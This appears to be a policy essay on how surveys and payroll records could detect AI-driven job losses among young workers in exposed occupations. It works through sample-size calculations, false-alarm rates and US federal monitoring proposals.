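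Economists took about a decade to agree that Chinese imports were a major cause of US manufacturing job losses. The 2001 recession and rising productivity could each explain why factories needed fewer workers, and research on earlier decades had found that trade did only modest harm to American workers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's *The China Syndrome* (2013) compared local areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Researchers still debate the scale of the losses, as Anthropic's economists point out.

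The Stanford economists found a pattern in AI-exposed work less than three years after ChatGPT's release, so detection has been much faster this time. Establishing the cause could still take years, partly because nobody records each task that AI does in place of a new employee, as customs officers do with each shipment of foreign furniture. Interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also make the cause harder to identify, much as the recession and rising productivity did then.

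Forecasts from the same period also show the danger of warning too early. Anthropic's economists cite a prominent study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. A list of exposed occupations shows where jobs could be lost, so researchers still have to check whether losses occur there.

Workers recognised some of the job losses from trade long before economists had measured the total. Groups of workers who said imports had caused their job losses could apply for help under a federal programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, and they often knew which foreign product had replaced theirs. But a graduate who gets no reply to a job application usually can't tell whether the employer chose someone else, cancelled the post or gave the work to AI.

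## How a survey built to detect AI displacement would have to work

A national average can hide a sharp rise in job fears within a small group of occupations. Suppose 5% of workers do highly exposed work, and the share of them who fear losing their job rises from 20% to 40%. If the share among other workers stays at 20%, the national figure rises only to 21%. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of up to about three points, and the margin for a change between two separate surveys can exceed four, so a one-point rise would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

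### How many people it would take

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two independent waves is:

people per wave = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who fear losing their job and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. With p at 50%, which requires the largest sample, detecting the one-point national change takes about 39,000 people per wave. Detecting the 20-point change among exposed workers takes 98 exposed workers, and a general survey of about 2,000 workers would include that many. Reporting exposed workers separately cuts the total sample needed by a factor of 20.

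But so far the missing jobs are mainly those of young people in exposed occupations, who are a much smaller group. Assume that 60% of 1,000 respondents are employed, that 7% of those are aged 22 to 25, and that 40% of those work in highly exposed occupations:

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.07 × 0.40 = 16.8

About 17 people remain, and the margin of error on their answers is about 24 points. These shares are close to those in the ADP payroll records, where the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38.3% of employment at all ages, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. (The earlier figure of about 50 for the New York Fed's panel was higher because it assumed that everyone had a job and counted two fifths of occupations as exposed.)

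| Change to detect in the group | Young exposed workers needed per wave | General sample needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 93,000 |
| 10 points | 392 | 23,000 |
| 20 points | 98 | 5,800 |

Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, calls even the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, inappropriate for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. A survey built to detect AI displacement would have to draw its sample from a list that already includes people's ages and occupations, such as payroll records. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI would have to make up a much larger share of the people invited than of the population.

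### What to ask, and whom

Workers should estimate their chance of losing their job within twelve months as a percentage, because analysts can later check those estimates against actual job losses. Percentages do not necessarily allow a smaller sample. Suppose 5% of the group become afraid and each raises their estimate by 40 points. The average rises by two points, and if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that rise takes about 2,450 people per wave, compared with 1,570 for a yes-or-no question. The survey should ask about losing a job for any reason before it mentions AI, since naming AI seems to inflate the answers.

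Interviewing the same people again reduces the sample needed, because comparing each person's answer with their earlier one cancels out lasting differences in how anxious people are. If answers in two waves have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample falls from 1,570 to 785. But people drop out of panels, perhaps especially after losing a job, and a 22-year-old is soon too old for the group, so the survey would need new recruits every year.

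The survey also has to record each person's occupation and how they and their employer use AI. The Project on Workforce's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* (2024) describes a model for this, the Real-Time Population Survey, which combines the government survey's core questions with questions about AI use. According to Goldschlag, its 2024 waves drew 2,500 to 5,000 responses. At the shares above, 5,000 responses would include only about 84 young exposed workers, so a survey of that size would need a large extra sample of them.

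Job seekers and new graduates need their own questions, because they have no job to fear losing. They could report how many applications they have sent, how many interviews they have had, and how likely they think they are to find work within three months. The occupation they are looking for, or their degree subject, can replace current occupation in the analysis. *Graduating into Disruption* uses degree subject in this way. Universities could help recruit students in their final year, before they start looking for work.

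Workers are also unreliable sources on why their employers hire or dismiss people, and Goldschlag says household surveys are badly suited to asking about it. Workers can still report whether their team is smaller than it was six months ago and whether the last person to leave was replaced. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes asking whether generative AI has changed the size of the respondent's team. Two separate questions would be better, because a worker can see whether the team's size has changed but may have to guess whether AI was the cause.

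The survey would have to ask managers the reasons for their hiring decisions. It could usefully ask how many of the next ten people to leave junior posts they expect to replace, and why. Goldschlag cites an international survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues in which about nine in ten firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about four in ten expected none over the next three. So managers do report expecting change, though an effect could mean more jobs as well as fewer.

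Managers' explanations will probably become less reliable with time. Goldschlag argues that the longer a company uses AI, the harder it becomes to separate AI's effects from those of the company's other changes over the same period. It makes most sense to ask managers about causes now, while they can still remember working without AI.

Wording matters just as much in a survey meant to track change. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. Some rewording is unavoidable as the technology changes. For a few waves after each change, half the sample should get the old question and half the new one, so that analysts can measure the effect of the wording.

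Finally, the survey should ask for permission to link answers to payroll records. These would show whether people who reported a high risk of losing their jobs did lose them, what happened to those who stopped replying, and whether anyone filled the posts they left. Analysts could also use the records to correct for respondents' tendency to exaggerate the risk. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reports that the government's existing linked records arrive four to six months late. They could therefore make later warnings more accurate, but would come too late to confirm a new one.

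### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

The comparison of exposed and unexposed workers described earlier, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes shared swings in mood but not the effect of news about AI. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in the average estimate of the chance of losing one's job, in percentage points:

| Cause of the change | Exposed workers | Unexposed workers | Difference |
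|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mood, such as an election | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| News about AI | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| What people see at their own workplace | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +12 | +6 | +6 |

The survey records only the bottom row. Half of the six-point difference comes from news about AI, which exposed workers follow more closely and take more personally. Even if nothing had changed at anyone's workplace, the difference would still be three points, which an analyst could mistake for displacement.

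A second comparison could remove much of the news effect. Translators at agencies that have adopted AI read the same articles as translators at agencies that haven't. If fear rises by three points more at the agencies using AI, the cause is probably something at those agencies. The survey therefore has to record employers' use of AI as well as occupation.

It is not a complete solution. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, companies may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring, and either would affect job security even if AI took over no work. A translation agency without AI may also lose clients to one that has it, putting its own translators in danger instead of its competitor's. News may also frighten people more when they have just watched the software do their work. Asking about unfilled posts as well as fears would help, since an article can change someone's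 expectations more easily than their memory of whether a colleague who left was replaced.

The comparison also requires a larger sample, because subtracting one group's change from another's combines the random errors of both. With two groups of equal size, each needs twice as many people as a single group would. This happens to cancel the reduction in sample size from re-interviewing the same people, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 exposed and 1,570 unexposed workers, all interviewed twice. Splitting the exposed group again by employers' use of AI would require more workers.

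Analysts should fix the list of occupations exposed to AI before looking at the survey answers, or they could keep redefining exposure until a gap appeared between exposed workers and others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) are an official starting point. The list would still need revising as AI improves, and workers in newly added occupations might already have reason to worry.

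### How many alarms would be true

Even an accurate survey would give many false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a new wave of AI displacement begins in 5% of years. The survey gives an alarm in 90% of those years and, wrongly, in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 imaginary years:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement begins | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| It does not begin | 95 | 855 | 950 |
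| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are true. The survey is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of displacement from 5% to 32% and a year without one lowers it to 0.6%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that displacement begins in 5% of years. If it begins in 20% of years, 69% of alarms are true. AI is improving fast and has probably already reduced some hiring, so 5% may well be too low for the next few years. There is no long history from which to estimate that rate or to check the 90% and 10% figures. Those two figures are also optimistic by the standard of existing indices, given how badly the forecasts of 2022 and 2025 turned out.

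Frequent publication makes false alarms more likely. The threshold used in the sample-size formula allows a 2.5% chance of a false rise in each comparison, and the same chance of a false fall. Over twelve independent monthly comparisons, the chance of at least one false rise is 26%. If the survey still caught 90% of real cases, only 15% of its alarms would be true. Searching through dozens of occupations each month for one that looks worrying would produce even more false alarms. To keep false alarms to 10% of years, a monthly survey would need a much stricter threshold, so it would either need a larger sample or miss more real cases.

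Adding a second source of evidence helps more than slightly improving the survey. Suppose every alarm prompts a check of hiring records that is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the survey's. Of the 45 true alarms, about 40 pass the check, along with 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is true 81% of the time. In practice, the two sources would not be fully independent, because a rise in interest rates could both cut hiring at software companies and frighten their programmers.

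### What response an alarm would justify

If an alarm has a 32% chance of being true, a measure that helps only when displacement is under way has to be worth at least three times its cost. Without a survey, the chance of displacement is 5%, and the measure would have to be worth at least 20 times its cost. The survey therefore changes the decision only for measures worth between three and 20 times their cost, since anything worth more is justified without an alarm.

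This calculation does not apply to measures that would be useful in any case. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, describes a call for policies that would help early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the research organisation Equitable Growth, likewise argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delay. If these arguments are right, a government should adopt such policies now, and a better warning system would matter less than its supporters think.

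An unconfirmed alarm could reasonably lead a government to survey more employers, release hiring data sooner, and reserve training places it can cancel later. It would be a poor reason to create a permanent benefit or tax AI use. The government should also announce the alarm carefully, because about two thirds of alarms would be false and fear can itself cause job losses.

*Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a December 2026 report from a task force run by the think tank SCSP with the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposes deciding in advance how to respond. The government would set measurable labour-market thresholds, and support for workers would start and grow as conditions crossed them. This would prevent arguments about whether a particular warning warrants a response. But a threshold based on the unemployment rate could miss a fall in hiring entirely, so at least one should be based on how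 many young people employers hire.

### Proposals for public monitoring

The American government's AI Action Plan told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to evaluate AI's effects on workers. GovAI, a research organisation, published a plan for it in December 2025. As set out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025), the hub would:

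- obtain anonymised data from AI developers on how people use their models
- obtain data on employment, pay and hiring from companies such as ADP, LinkedIn and Indeed
- support new questions about AI in federal surveys of households and businesses
- appoint a voluntary committee of experts to analyse the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

In this plan, surveys only measure how much workers use AI and how much companies spend on it. The experts make the forecasts, and none of the four parts uses workers' fears as a signal.

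The more detailed proposal of June 2026, which Goldschlag attributes to Sam Manning of GovAI, is similar. Manning suggests adding three monthly questions about AI use to the Current Population Survey. A longer annual set includes one question about the future: "How do you think generative AI will affect your future job prospects?" The possible answers are that it will improve them, worsen them or have no effect. The question includes no deadline and no percentage, so nobody could later check whether the answers were right. It would also go only to people who use generative AI at work, so it would miss a clerk whose employer was automating her job without giving her the software.

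Manning also proposes adding questions to a new national study of young people that begins collecting data in 2027 and will follow them for decades. The study could show how early use of AI affects careers, and it would include people before they find their first job. But such a study is better for understanding displacement than for detecting it quickly.

It is still unclear whether the hub will be a monitoring system. The government's page *AI workforce hub* describes a research lab that will combine public and private data, which would be one, but GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes a set of resources for AI literacy, training and data sharing, which would not.

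Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill in Congress that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would go further and require certain employers to report jobs left unfilled because of AI, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. These reports could measure lost hiring directly if companies answered honestly. The Labor Department is seeking voluntary data, but the Conference Board warns that companies where AI's effects on the workforce are most sensitive may decline to take part.

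### Spending the money on payroll data instead

The ADP payroll sample used at Stanford includes about 340,000 workers aged 22 to 25, compared with the 17 young exposed workers in a survey of 1,000, so sampling error is a minor problem. Payroll records also count people in jobs, so an election or an alarming article changes them only if employers act on it.

The government could collect better data than ADP's, which cover an unrepresentative group of firms and depend on a private company's willingness to share them. Nearly all American employers already send states a quarterly record of what each employee earns, but most states do not ask for the employee's occupation. Goldschlag and Manning both want to add it, and Washington State has started to require it. Goldschlag suggests that the Census Bureau could also take occupations from tax returns.

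Goldschlag and Manning disagree about what to do with the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Goldschlag would use it to ask employers how many hires and departures were due to AI. A group of senators wants it to collect the occupations of people hired and leaving. Manning opposes this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form could lead some to stop responding. Goldschlag agrees with Manning that wage records are a better source for occupations, since they cover almost everyone on a payroll.

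Goldschlag estimates that the main statistics from wage records are published after a delay of about nine months. But employers must also report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass these reports to a national directory at least twice a month. If the government added occupations to the reports and published the totals promptly, a fall in the hiring of young programmers could show up within weeks. Since fear of AI has mostly risen after hiring weakened, these totals would probably give earlier warning than any existing confidence survey.

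Companies would have to match their job titles to official occupation codes. States control what the wage records contain, so Congress would have to persuade, pay or compel them to add those codes. The records also omit freelancers, and they can't show why an employer stopped hiring. Linking them to business surveys would show whether hiring fell more at companies that use AI, but it wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

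A large new household survey would be difficult to run and fund. Response rates for government household surveys have been falling for years while the cost of reaching people has risen, as Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) reports. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are already undermining the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Paying for a new survey might take money from the surveys that produce the unemployment rate.

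For these reasons, hiring records should probably come first. But they only show decisions employers have already made, so a smaller survey may still be worthwhile. It would ask managers which posts they intend to leave empty, and graduates and freelancers whether work is becoming harder to find. Payroll records could supply the list of employers and young workers to contact, which would avoid interviewing 93,000 people to find 1,570.
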